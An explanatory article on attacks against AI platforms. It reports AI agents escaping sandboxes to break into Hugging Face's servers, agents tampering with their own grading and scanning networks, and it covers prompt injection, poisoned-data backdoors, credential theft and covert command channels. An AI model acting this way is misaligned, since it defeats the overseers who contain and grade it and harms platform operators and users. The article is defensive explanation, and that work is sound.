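# How malicious datasets and disposable sandboxes are used to break into AI platforms, and how platforms are isolated

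## What an AI platform runs for strangers, and the stages of an intrusion

An AI platform is a service that stores, processes, trains or runs AI models and data for many users on shared machines. One example is Hugging Face, whose website hosts models and datasets that users upload. Companies that train their own models, such as OpenAI, keep similar systems for their researchers. Much of the work on these platforms involves opening files that strangers made and running programs that no employee has read, including programs written by AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands). Platforms usually put the riskier work in a sandbox, an environment meant to confine the code that runs in it. The sandbox is often disposable, meaning the platform creates it for one task and then deletes it.

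An intruder can enter through either kind of work. A malicious dataset has files or settings that attack the computer that opens them, and a flaw in a sandbox can let the code inside escape. From there, the intruder is often close to the clusters that run the rest of the platform. The subject drew wide attention in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and used malicious datasets to enter Hugging Face's production servers.

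### From upload to preview

Suppose a climate researcher uploads a dataset to Hugging Face, made up of one large file of temperature readings and a short text file that describes it. The dataset's page later shows the readings as a table, 100 rows to a page, with a small graph above each column and a search box. The researcher can also choose which files the table shows by adding a block of settings to the descriptive file, according to *Data Studio*, Hugging Face's guide to this feature.

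Hugging Face's computers produce that table. Whenever a user creates or changes a dataset, the website notifies a separate service, which adds a job to a queue. A dataset worker, a server process that opens uploaded datasets to convert or preview them, takes the job and stores the result in a database, according to Hugging Face's *Developer guide*. Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* describes three kinds of job. One finds out how the dataset is divided into parts, such as data for training a model and data for testing it. Another reads the first 100 rows. The third downloads the data, converts it to Parquet (a format that stores a table column by column, which makes large tables quick to search) and publishes the converted copy on the site. For datasets not already in Parquet, the conversion covers only the first 5 gigabytes.

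This arrangement helps an intruder in two ways. The upload itself triggers a job inside the platform's own network, so the intruder doesn't have to trick anyone into opening anything. The service also accepts many kinds of data. Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer* covers images, speech, text and tables in more than 100,000 datasets, so the workers need software for many file formats, each with its own features and bugs.

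Some formats allow a file to point to data stored in another file, which is useful for large scientific collections. If the climate file points to something on the worker's own disk, and the worker's software follows the pointer, the preview will show the contents of the worker's private files in place of the temperatures. This is called file disclosure, and here the platform itself delivers the stolen text to the intruder as rows in a table. Some software also evaluates a setting as a small formula, and an uploader who controls the formula may be able to make the worker run commands of the uploader's choice. This is called code execution, and it is more useful to the intruder, who can then do whatever the worker can do.

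### The machines underneath

The worker that opens the climate file runs in a container, an isolated group of processes that shares its host machine's operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware). On Linux, namespaces limit what those processes can see, and control groups limit how much processor time and memory they can use. A flaw in the shared kernel can let a process escape its container. A micro virtual machine, a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel, gives stronger isolation.

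Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, groups containers into pods. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes places on a machine, and it holds one or more containers that share storage and a network address. Kubernetes' *Pods* calls them "relatively ephemeral, disposable entities", and the system replaces a pod when its machine fails. That machine is called a node. In Google Cloud's version of Kubernetes every node is a virtual machine, while elsewhere it can be a physical one. A cluster is a group of nodes that operators manage together. Hugging Face ran its dataset viewer on Kubernetes clusters in Amazon's cloud, according to deployment notes it published with the code. So the climate file ends up in a container, in a pod, on a node, in a cluster, and other pods with quite different jobs may be running on the same node.

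To process the climate dataset, the worker has to write to the database and publish the Parquet copy on the site. If a dataset contains pictures or sound, the worker also has to save those to shared storage. Hugging Face offers previews of private datasets to paying customers, so some part of the service must be able to read private data. Each of these tasks normally requires a service credential, a key or token that one program uses to prove its identity to another. A process that opens strangers' files therefore has good reasons to hold credentials that an attacker would want.

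Credentials reach a pod in several ways. An operator can put them in the pod's environment, a list of named values that the programs inside can read. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face reported that its pod's environment contained secrets and tokens, in a passage reproduced by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Kubernetes also supplies credentials through service accounts, which give the processes in a pod an identity they can present to the cluster's API server, the program that receives instructions for the whole cluster, according to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*. The tokens for these accounts used to be long-lived. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* explains that in current versions they expire, and stop working once Kubernetes deletes the pod, though an operator can still create one that never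 expires.

The remaining route is the metadata service, an address inside a cloud machine that hands out information about it, including temporary credentials. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* describes how a program on one of Amazon's machines gets keys this way, with the permissions the owner has given the machine, and how Amazon replaces the keys automatically before they expire. This spares programmers from storing passwords in their code. But a Kubernetes node in the cloud is such a machine, and unless the operator blocks the address, a process in a pod may be able to collect the node's credentials, which can allow things that the worker's own do not. AWS also warns that programs that make web requests on behalf of others, such as proxies, can expose these keys. An intruder who cannot reach the metadata service may get a server that can reach it to make the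 request, which is a form of server-side request forgery.

Outbound access means the network connections that a machine may open to the outside, and it determines whether an intruder can get anything back out. The climate worker needs very little. A sandbox for an AI agent often needs more, because the agent may have to install software. OpenAI described its research sandboxes as containers created for each run, with the network boundary controlled separately from the container. Software packages came through a package proxy, an internal server that fetches packages from the internet for machines that aren't allowed to fetch them directly. Such a sandbox has two boundaries, one around the processes and one around the network, and either can fail while the other holds.

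Operators also tend to overestimate what they have blocked. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives the example of the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code, which blocked ordinary web connections but still allowed domain name system (DNS) lookups, which translate website names into network addresses. The security company Check Point showed that these lookups alone could carry instructions into the sandbox and data out of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it.

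### Three things called poisoned data

People use "poisoned" for three kinds of dataset that harm different things. Data poisoning, in the strict sense, means adding training examples that change what a model learns. For example, someone could add false readings to the climate file so that a forecasting model goes wrong whenever a certain weather station appears in its input. Programs that open the file would work normally, and the damage would appear only in the trained model. An anonymous writer claims in *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* to have uploaded a dataset with a hidden backdoor of this sort. It had about 2,400 downloads before Hugging Face removed it in April 2026, within 48 hours of the writer's own report. The story rests on the writer's word, and the writer admits to not knowing how many models trained on the data or whether the backdoor ever worked. People who poison training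 data usually don't know this, because any effect comes later, in somebody else's model.

A malicious dataset harms the computer that reads it. The attack doesn't require training a model, and the intruder may learn within minutes whether it worked. Such datasets are the main subject here because they lead most directly to a platform's machines.

An attacker can also plant text that misleads an AI agent, which is known as prompt injection. The description of the climate dataset might include a sentence telling AI assistants to download and run some program. A worker would handle the sentence as ordinary text, but a language model receives its user's request and the contents of the files it reads as one stream of text, so it may treat the sentence as part of its instructions. If the agent follows the sentence, can run commands and holds credentials, the attacker gains some use of both.

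Poisoned training examples can also reach infrastructure indirectly. A model might learn from them to write insecure code, or to behave differently when its input contains a chosen phrase. This endangers servers once somebody puts the model's code into production or lets the model act as an agent with access to them. One dataset could carry all three attacks, and a scan for one would not necessarily find the others, since a check for dangerous files will not detect false temperatures in a table.

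### Three uses of a disposable environment

Short-lived environments turn up in accounts of these intrusions in three different positions, and it matters which one is meant.

The first, the dataset worker's pod, is the intruder's target. It belongs to the platform, runs the platform's code and holds its credentials. It is disposable only in the loose Kubernetes sense that another pod can replace it. Hugging Face's workers took one job after another from a shared queue, so a compromised worker could still be running when the next user's dataset arrived.

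By contrast, a sandbox built for an AI agent runs untrusted code by design, and the danger is that the code gets out. Ideally the sandbox contains nothing worth stealing. Its weak points are the things it must share with the outside: the kernel, if it is a container, and any service it is allowed to contact, such as a package proxy.

Intruders also use disposable environments as a base. Many companies rent out short-lived machines, and some of their customers leave programs on them that will run code for anyone who asks. An intruder can take over such a program and attack from there. A third party's computer used this way is called a staging machine. The victim sees connections from an ordinary cloud provider, and evidence may be lost when the environment is deleted. In July 2026 the agents used such a base, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it.

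Deleting a compromised environment gives the defender only limited protection. Deleting a worker's pod cancels the tokens tied to that pod, but not a long-lived key that somebody has already copied. Deleting an agent's sandbox does not remove what the agent wrote to a shared server outside it. Losing its base may also be only a nuisance for an automated intruder. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian's collection of extracts from Hugging Face's timeline, describes an agent whose short-lived environments each started from scratch, and which rebuilt its tools every time and carried on.

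### The stages of an intrusion

The path from an uploaded file to a platform's clusters has six stages:

1. Delivery: the intruder uploads the dataset and so gets a program inside the platform to open a file of the intruder's making.
2. First execution or file disclosure: the intruder can now run commands with the worker's permissions, or at least read files that the worker can read.
3. Credential theft: the intruder obtains keys and tokens that other systems accept, and can pose as the worker or as the machine beneath it.
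4. Control of the node: the intruder has full control of one machine, including the other pods on it with their data and credentials.
5. Movement to other clusters: the intruder reaches systems that never handled the dataset, a step called lateral movement.
6. Removal of data: the intruder holds copies outside the platform, where no repair of the platform can get them back.

If an intruder starts in an agent's sandbox, escaping the sandbox replaces the delivery and first execution stages, and the later stages are much the same.

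Real intrusions do not always follow this order. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a short first account of the July intrusion, the intruder takes control of the node before stealing cloud and cluster credentials. A later summary of the same events, Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner*, puts two rounds of credential theft before control of the node and another after it. These accounts are compatible because an intruder gathers credentials at each stage, starting with the worker's own, then the node's, then those of everything else on the node. File disclosure can also yield working credentials before the intruder runs any commands. SANS Internet Storm Center, writing before either company had published its full account, judged that service credentials "did the heavy lifting" once the agents could run code.

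An intruder can also use a stolen credential to take control of the node without exploiting any flaw in the container. Kubernetes allows privileged pods, which operators need for maintenance. These pods run with most of the usual isolation switched off and can have the node's whole disk attached. If the stolen credential permits creating a privileged pod, the intruder can simply request one from the cluster.

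A command channel runs alongside the later stages and lets an intruder send instructions to a compromised machine and get results back. Akamai puts it last of its seven steps, but the intruder needs it much earlier. In Hugging Face's own account, the agents set one up before they moved into the cluster. Most networks make it hard to connect to a worker from outside, so intruders usually have the worker fetch its instructions from a public website. A platform that publishes datasets is such a website, so a worker whose outbound access is limited to that platform can still pick up commands from one public dataset and leave stolen files in another.

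## Up to 2025: model and dataset files that run code, and the first cluster takeovers

For years, an attacker could make an upload run code without finding any flaw in a platform's software, because some model and dataset files contained programs that ran when the files were opened. Hugging Face and others gradually replaced these files with plainer ones. Meanwhile, researchers uploaded their own programs to commercial AI platforms to see how far they could get, and criminals began taking over AI clusters that their owners had left open to the internet.

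### Models stored as pickle files

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers share a model by saving its weights in a file. For a long time the usual format was pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. It was the default in PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*.

Pickle can store almost any Python object, and this flexibility makes it dangerous. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the original object, and these can include fetching a function by name and calling it. An ordinary file uses them to create an array and fill it with numbers, but a malicious file can name a function that runs commands on the computer. Python calls that function while the file is still loading, before the program can inspect anything. The attacker can leave the real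 weights in place so that the model works normally afterwards. Calling functions during loading is part of pickle's design, and the official documentation warns that the format is unsafe.

Hugging Face built a replacement format, safetensors, whose files contain no instructions. A safetensors file consists of a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, according to Hugging Face's April 2026 announcement, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*. A program that reads the file only has to copy numbers into memory.

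Hugging Face, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and Stability AI, which makes image generators, had the security company Trail of Bits check the new library. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues reported in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (3 May 2023) that they found no flaw that would let a file run code. However, the library accepted some files that were also valid in a second format, and its developers corrected this. The results allowed all three organisations to move towards making safetensors the default, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

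Safetensors is now the default format for models on Hugging Face. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loading function by default accepts only a limited set of functions from a pickle file. But many old pickle files remain in use, and Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (September 2025) still described pickle as a pervasive security problem.

Moving old models to the new format created another weak point, because a converter has to open the old file before it can write the new one. Hugging Face ran a service that converted models on request. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* recounts how the security company HiddenLayer built a malicious PyTorch model to attack it. According to Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks*, an attacker could have used the service to send changes to any repository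 on the platform, and could have hijacked the models that other people submitted. The service was dangerous because the same program opened strangers' files and had the right to propose changes across the whole site.

Safetensors also protects only the weights. A language model comes with other files, including one that converts its numerical output into text. In May 2026, HiddenLayer showed that a single edit to this file could send the model's web requests, and any credentials in them, through an attacker's server (Culafi, 2026, *Hugging Face Packages Weaponized With a Single File Tweak*). The model would probably still seem to work. The attack affects only models that people run on their own machines.

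### Scanning for dangerous files

In 2024 Hugging Face said it had not banned pickle because too many people still used the format, often for low-risk work. The company instead chose a "middle ground" of warnings, scanning and stronger isolation of the machines that ran models. Its scanner listed the functions that each uploaded pickle file would make Python import and marked files whose lists included dangerous ones, but users could still download the marked models.

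JFrog, a software security company, ran its own scans of new uploads several times a day. In early 2024, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported that JFrog had found about 100 models with harmful contents, after excluding false alarms. Of these, 95 percent were PyTorch models, and the rest used TensorFlow Keras, another library whose files can contain code. One model connected to an address on a South Korean research network and gave whoever was at the other end control of the computer that loaded it. JFrog's researchers connected a decoy machine, stocked with fake secrets, to an attacker's server, but the connection closed a day later without anyone sending a command.

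It is unclear how many criminals were behind these models. JFrog counted only contents that it considered harmful, but it concluded that most of the "malicious" code on the site came from researchers and bounty hunters who wanted to show that they could run code. Users reported one model as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it. JFrog later found 400 models with malicious code among more than a million, according to Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*.

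Researchers also got past Hugging Face's scanner, which compared the functions in a file with a list of dangerous ones. Some of Python's many functions can run other code, and an attacker needs only one of these that the list lacks. JFrog's team uploaded a demonstration model that used such a function, and its page showed no warning. Another company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that the scanner had missed because their files were damaged. Python ran the harmful part before it reached the damage, while the scanner failed on the whole file. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, the ReversingLabs researcher called lists of forbidden functions "not scalable or adaptable".

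The scanner that Trail of Bits released in 2025 instead permits only functions on a list of safe ones, so finding an obscure function no longer helps an attacker. However, some legitimate but unusual models will fail to load. Hugging Face has also added outside scanners. JFrog's tool tries to reduce false alarms, because code inside a model's weights is not always malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Hugging Face says that Protect AI's scanner covers pickle, Keras and other formats.

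### Datasets that came with programs

Datasets had a similar problem, although the program was visible. Data comes in many layouts, and the climate researcher's readings might be stored in a thousand compressed files on a university's server. Hugging Face's datasets library, which programmers use to download and open datasets from the site, therefore accepted loading scripts. The researcher could upload a short Python program that fetched the files, unpacked them and turned them into rows. Everyone who loaded the dataset then ran that program on their own computer. A loading script could do anything else a Python program can do, and users could run it without reading it.

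Previews exposed Hugging Face's own servers to this risk, because a worker had to run such a dataset's script to show its rows. Hugging Face eventually turned off the viewer for datasets with scripts because "some people were abusing it", according to a reply in *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, a thread on the company's forum. The reply advised uploaders to remove the script and use a supported format such as CSV or Parquet.

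The library itself kept running scripts for some time if the user had turned on a setting to trust the code. Hugging Face removed the setting and support for scripts in version 4.0.0, released in July 2025. Some well-known datasets then stopped loading, including CoNLL-2003, a standard test of whether software can find names in news text. In another forum thread, *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user with this error learned that they could load a converted copy or go back to version 3.6.0 or earlier. The old versions still run scripts, so the change protects only people who have updated.

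### Poisoned training data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that data poisoning was cheaper than most people had assumed. They studied image collections that consist of captions and web links, so each user downloads the pictures afresh. Some of the linked websites no longer exist, and anyone can buy their expired addresses and put new pictures there. The researchers calculated that for about 60 dollars they could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in either of two collections with hundreds of millions of entries. Earlier experiments had shown that a share that small could be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. The researchers bought some addresses and recorded requests for the missing images, but served no poisoned ones. They also described an attack on text from Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots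 of its articles on a predictable schedule. An attacker could edit an article just before its snapshot, leaving volunteers too little time to undo the change. Their proposed defences included having the makers of image collections publish a digital fingerprint of each picture, so that users can discard any that have changed.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether larger language models take more poisoned documents to attack. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), adding 100, 250 or 500 documents in which ordinary text was followed by a trigger phrase and then nonsense. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce nonsense after the phrase, although the largest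 had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, the attack did not work reliably. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. People had often assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. However, producing nonsense is a simple behaviour, and the experiment does not show whether the same number of documents would be enough to plant something more dangerous, such as writing insecure code, in a much larger model.

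Neither attack alone gives the attacker access to a cluster, because the machines that download and train on a poisoned picture or document don't run it as code.

### Research on shared AI services

Many AI platforms also run uploaded models on their own machines, so that visitors can try them or customers can use them over the internet. If a model file contains a program, that program runs inside the platform. In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz tested how well three such platforms isolated a customer's program from everything else.

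Wiz's researchers looked at the Hugging Face service that runs models for visitors. Any user could upload a pickle model, and the platform would run it even if the scanner had marked it as dangerous. The researchers added code to a copy of GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model, and uploaded it as a private model. When they sent it a prompt, their code ran in a pod on a Kubernetes cluster in Amazon's cloud.

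The boundary between the pod and its node failed. The pod could reach the metadata service, so the researchers collected the node's credentials and used them to authenticate to the cluster as the node. They could then list the cluster's pods and read secrets that let them move further. Wiz described the open metadata service as a fairly common misconfiguration or insecure default in Amazon's version of Kubernetes, and recommended a setting that keeps pods from reaching it.

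The researchers found another weakness in Spaces, the Hugging Face service that hosts users' applications. Users supply a recipe for building a container image, the set of files from which a container starts. The finished application ran under tight restrictions, but its build commands ran in a different environment. From there the researchers could reach an internal store of images that also served other customers, and could overwrite any image in it. An attacker could have used this to put harmful code into other people's applications. Hugging Face reported that it had resolved all the issues related to the research, and it began using Wiz's products to find vulnerabilities and check its cloud settings.

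Attackers could also use pickle files to break into Google's Vertex AI. In *Pickle in the Middle*, Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a flaw in the software that customers use to upload models. The software chose predictable names for its storage areas and did not check who owned them, so an attacker with an ordinary Google account could intercept another customer's upload, substitute a malicious model and run code in the infrastructure that served it. Google has fixed the flaw.

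Replicate, the next platform in Wiz's series, let customers upload whole container images, so running code there required no trick. Much of its isolation worked. The researchers' pod had no special privileges and no service account, so it could not give instructions to the cluster. But Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a second container in the same pod, which belonged to Replicate and passed requests to the model. Containers in a pod share a network, so the researchers could reach this container's open, unencrypted connection to a central queue that held many customers' requests. They had no password for the queue, but they inserted their own instructions into the connection, which Replicate's container had already authenticated.

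They tested this on a request from another of their own accounts. They redirected it so that both the question and the model's answer came to their server, and showed that they could change the answer. According to *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024), Replicate's staff had known that this traffic needed encryption but believed that container isolation gave them more time. They had overlooked the shared network. On 2 February 2024, less than 24 hours after speaking with Wiz, Replicate removed the network privileges that made the attack possible, and by 20 February it had encrypted all internal traffic from the pods that ran models. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

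The most complete takeover was at SAP AI Core, where business customers of the German software company SAP train and run models. SAP let customers run their own code there. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes a proxy beside each customer's container that blocked almost all network traffic. SAP also checked customers' settings and refused some, such as running as the machine's administrator, but it missed two dangerous settings. One exposed the proxy's access token to the researchers, and the other let them run code as the proxy's user, which was exempt from the traffic rules.

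The internal network had few further barriers. Six shared file stores held customers' code and training data and required no password. A logging service gave out Amazon keys to anyone who requested its configuration. An old server for installing software accepted instructions without checking who sent them, and the researchers used it to create a pod with administrator rights over the whole cluster. From there they could read customers' secrets, including keys to accounts in other companies' clouds. Wiz reported the flaws to SAP on 25 January 2024. SAP made a first repair in February, but the researchers got around it within two weeks. SAP finished the repairs on 15 May. Wiz argued that escaping the network rules would have been a minor incident if the internal services had required credentials.

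None of these attacks broke the container itself, but in 2025 Wiz's researchers showed that they could do so. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to the NVIDIA graphics processors most AI platforms depend on. The toolkit checked a list of file locations for safety and then attached them to the container one by one, but attaching the first could change where the next one led. A customer who supplied a specially made image could therefore access the node's whole file system.

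At Replicate, the researchers found a password on the node that again gave them access to the central queue, despite the earlier repairs. On DigitalOcean's Paperspace platform, the node held powerful credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, and the researchers could reach customers' secrets, source code and models. They used a zero-day, a vulnerability that NVIDIA did not yet know about, so neither platform could have installed a fix beforehand. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit.

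### Attacks on exposed Ray clusters

Criminals were also entering AI clusters without uploading a model or escaping a container. Ray, an open-source program maintained by the company Anyscale, spreads AI work across many machines. Anyone who could connect to its control panel could submit a job containing any code, without a password. Ray's makers expected each owner to secure the network around the cluster, which was the only boundary, but many owners left the control panel open to the internet.

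When researchers reported this in late 2023, Anyscale disputed that it was a vulnerability, since running submitted code is what Ray is for. Many security scanners ignore disputed vulnerabilities, so many owners received no warning. In March 2024 Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reported that attackers had already broken into thousands of servers. The attackers installed cryptocurrency miners, and the machines also exposed database passwords, private login keys and tokens for services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face. Some clusters could also send commands to Kubernetes. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign from September 2023. That date is uncertain because Oligo inferred it from when one of the attackers' servers began accepting connections. The first mining program it found dated from 21 February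 2024.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), a report by two researchers at Oligo, counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet in November 2025, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. Some were decoys set up by other researchers, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised. Once inside a cluster, the attackers told Ray's own scheduler to start their program on every machine, so they could spread through the cluster without exploiting another flaw. Infected machines checked GitLab, a public code-hosting site, for new instructions every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and within five days they had moved to GitHub. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded from the style of the attack code that a language model had written parts of it.

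Ray has since added a shared token that works like a password. When it is enabled, every machine and user of a cluster must present it. According to Ray's documentation, the token was optional when version 2.52 introduced it, became the default for clusters on a single computer in version 2.59, and is the default for all clusters from version 2.61, though owners can turn it off. The token never expires, so anyone who steals it gains lasting access. Ray's *Security* still tells owners to keep clusters on a controlled network and run only trusted code, because Ray does not isolate the jobs in a cluster from one another.

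### What operators expected by 2025

By the end of 2025, platform operators generally considered uploads dangerous when they contained programs. Hugging Face had therefore withdrawn loading scripts, scanned pickle files and moved most models to safetensors, and it recommended plain formats such as Parquet for data. Operators expected containers to confine any code that still got in, as Replicate had when it postponed its encryption. Ben-Sasson and Riancho had already warned that containers should not be the only barrier, and recommended virtual machines or similar protection for code from strangers. Wiz's published work on Hugging Face covered the services that run models and applications, but not the dataset viewer, which intruders attacked in July 2026. The viewer's workers opened strangers' files while holding credentials.

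## Late 2025 to mid-2026: disposable sandboxes and AI agents that carry out intrusions

While platforms were rejecting uploads that contained programs, AI companies were building systems to run huge numbers of programs that their own models had written and no person had read. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes an early system at OpenAI, which only had to run generated code against tests. By late 2025 models were working as agents, and every attempt at a task needed a small computer environment that the agent could explore, change and sometimes break.

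### Why AI companies create so many sandboxes

Much of the demand for sandboxes comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training system adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon does this for software repair. The agent gets a sandbox with a software project and a description of a bug. It reads files, runs commands and edits the code over many turns. When it stops, the training system copies its changes into a second sandbox, runs the project's tests there and turns the result into a score. The system ignores changes to the test settings, because agents have sometimes tampered with their own grading. In two weeks of October 2026, Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs.

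The Chinese company DeepSeek works on a larger scale. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3 million sandboxes a day on some 160 machines, with up to 380,000 running at once. A single job may request 32,000 of them. Half of the containers lasted less than about 17 minutes, though one in a hundred lasted more than three hours. Sandboxes are idle most of the time, while the model, which runs elsewhere, generates the next step. About 90 percent of them used no more than 5 percent of the processor capacity they had requested, so DeepSeek can put thousands on one machine, but one agent can then disrupt many others. In one case, an agent searched all the files on its system, which triggered a bug that crashed the kernel.

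Companies also use sandboxes to test finished models, with much the same set-up but no training step, and to run code for customers. In Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code in a container with temporary storage for that session, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Coding agents on a programmer's own computer often have lighter protection. In July 2026, users still had to turn on the sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of 11 such systems.

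### What a sandbox contains

A sandbox for software work normally holds a basic Linux system, a copy of the project, the libraries and tools the project needs, and a helper program that receives the agent's commands. In one week DeepSeek's containers used 11,266 different base systems and 102,171 different project folders. That is too many to prepare by hand, so DeepSeek has agents build them. The agent working in a sandbox often has administrator rights there so that it can install software.

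Amazon keeps service account tokens out of its sandbox pods. Outbound access is harder to remove, because some software fails its tests without it. When Yan and colleagues checked 500 fixes known to be correct, 11 got a different verdict in sandboxes with no outbound access. DeepSeek therefore sets network rules for each task, and may allow downloads of Python packages but not JavaScript ones. Its agents used the remaining access in unexpected ways, scanning the network for services they could reach and using a package proxy to fetch published code that already solved their task.

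Network rules can also fail without anyone noticing. In a check at Amazon, six pods labelled as having no outbound access could all reach the internet, because the software that created them had not installed the block. In another check, an unrelated pod could run commands inside other people's sandboxes. Amazon fixed both problems.

### Containers, gVisor and micro virtual machines

A program cannot open a file or a network connection by itself. It has to make a request, known as a system call, to a kernel. The main kinds of sandbox differ in which kernel handles these calls.

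In a plain container, the host's kernel handles a program's system calls, which is why a kernel flaw can let the program out. A program can also escape through a bug in the software that starts containers, such as the NVIDIA toolkit flaw that Wiz found, or through a careless setting, such as privileged mode or access to the container system's control interface.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products for running AI-written code on one server. They measured what each product exposed but did not try to break out. Daytona, the only plain-container product, exposed 10 of 28 details about the host, including the serial numbers of its disks. It also exposed the exact kernel version, which an intruder could use to choose which published flaws to try. Docker, the most common container system, normally blocks some of the riskier system calls, but Daytona ran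 its containers in privileged mode, which turned off that protection.

Companies accept these risks because containers are fast and run almost any Linux software. Amazon's service took about 2 seconds to create a container, or 3.7 seconds with its network restrictions. The code runs with administrator rights inside the container, on a kernel it shares with unrelated work. Yan and colleagues say they "do not claim protection against a malicious co-tenant".

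gVisor, which OpenAI chose for its 2021 sandbox, puts another program between the container and the host. This program acts as a kernel. It handles the container's system calls itself, and makes a limited set of its own to the host when it needs something. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests it could make only 84 kinds. The host's kernel is still shared, but the code inside the container cannot reach it directly. An intruder would normally need a flaw in gVisor, and then another in the small part of the host's kernel that gVisor can use. It revealed 2 of the 28 details, the host's total memory and its product name.

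gVisor's overhead depends on the work. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a design for AI agents in healthcare, gives it as 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20 to 40 percent for reading files sequentially. This makes little difference to an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model. Compiling software is a worse case because, as *Sandlock* (2026) points out, build tools can depend on exact details of Linux that gVisor does not reproduce. Amazon did not measure gVisor's speed, and rejected it partly because it did not fully support the packet filter that blocks outbound access.

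An intruder who takes over the kernel of a micro virtual machine is still inside that machine. The machine shares with its host the hardware, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, and a program called the virtual machine monitor, which supplies its virtual disk and network card. A flaw in the monitor or in that part of the kernel can let an intruder out. The best-known monitor is Firecracker, which Amazon uses in services that run its customers' code. The sandbox companies E2B and Vercel also use it, according to *SideKernel* (2026). Firecracker offers few virtual devices, which leaves less to attack. E2B's product revealed none of the 28 details. However, the version of Firecracker that its self-hosted edition installed by default had not changed in 399 days, so customers could be running software with old flaws despite its strong design.

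A Firecracker micro virtual machine starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026). It uses more memory than a container because it runs its own kernel and may keep a second copy of data that the host already holds. DeepSeek has run up to 3,200 containers on one node but only 800 micro virtual machines. Most rented cloud servers are already virtual machines, so to run them Amazon's team would have needed physical servers or a way to run one virtual machine inside another.

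DeepSeek uses containers for ordinary software tasks and micro virtual machines for security tasks. It runs the containers inside larger virtual machines, so code that escapes a container is still inside a virtual machine.

Strong isolation has another drawback for defenders. Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork runs its agent's code in a full virtual machine, and the security software on customers' computers could not monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine itself held up well, but the network boundary Anthropic built around it failed. A proxy let the machine contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could instruct Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service, because the proxy checked the destination address but not the account.

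### What short-lived environments offer an intruder

Anyone can rent environments like these, and some services start one within a second or so. Defenders often spot an automated attack because many requests arrive from one network address, which they can then block. But an intruder who moves between rented environments sends requests from many addresses, and blocking them all may also cut off other customers of the same cloud provider.

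Deleting an environment destroys the evidence in it unless the provider has kept copies, and even a careful operator may not have copies. Amazon's sandbox service kept no log of requests to its sandboxes, so nobody could check later whether someone had misused one.

Disposable sandboxes also make it easy to try again. If an attempt crashes the machine, the intruder starts another from the same image, and an agent can do this without a person directing each attempt. Hugging Face reported that the July intruder had carried out many thousands of actions from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes".

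### Agents in real intrusions before July 2026

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations, the first widely reported case of an AI agent carrying out intrusions. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The intrusions did not depend on disposable environments. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published that November, reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

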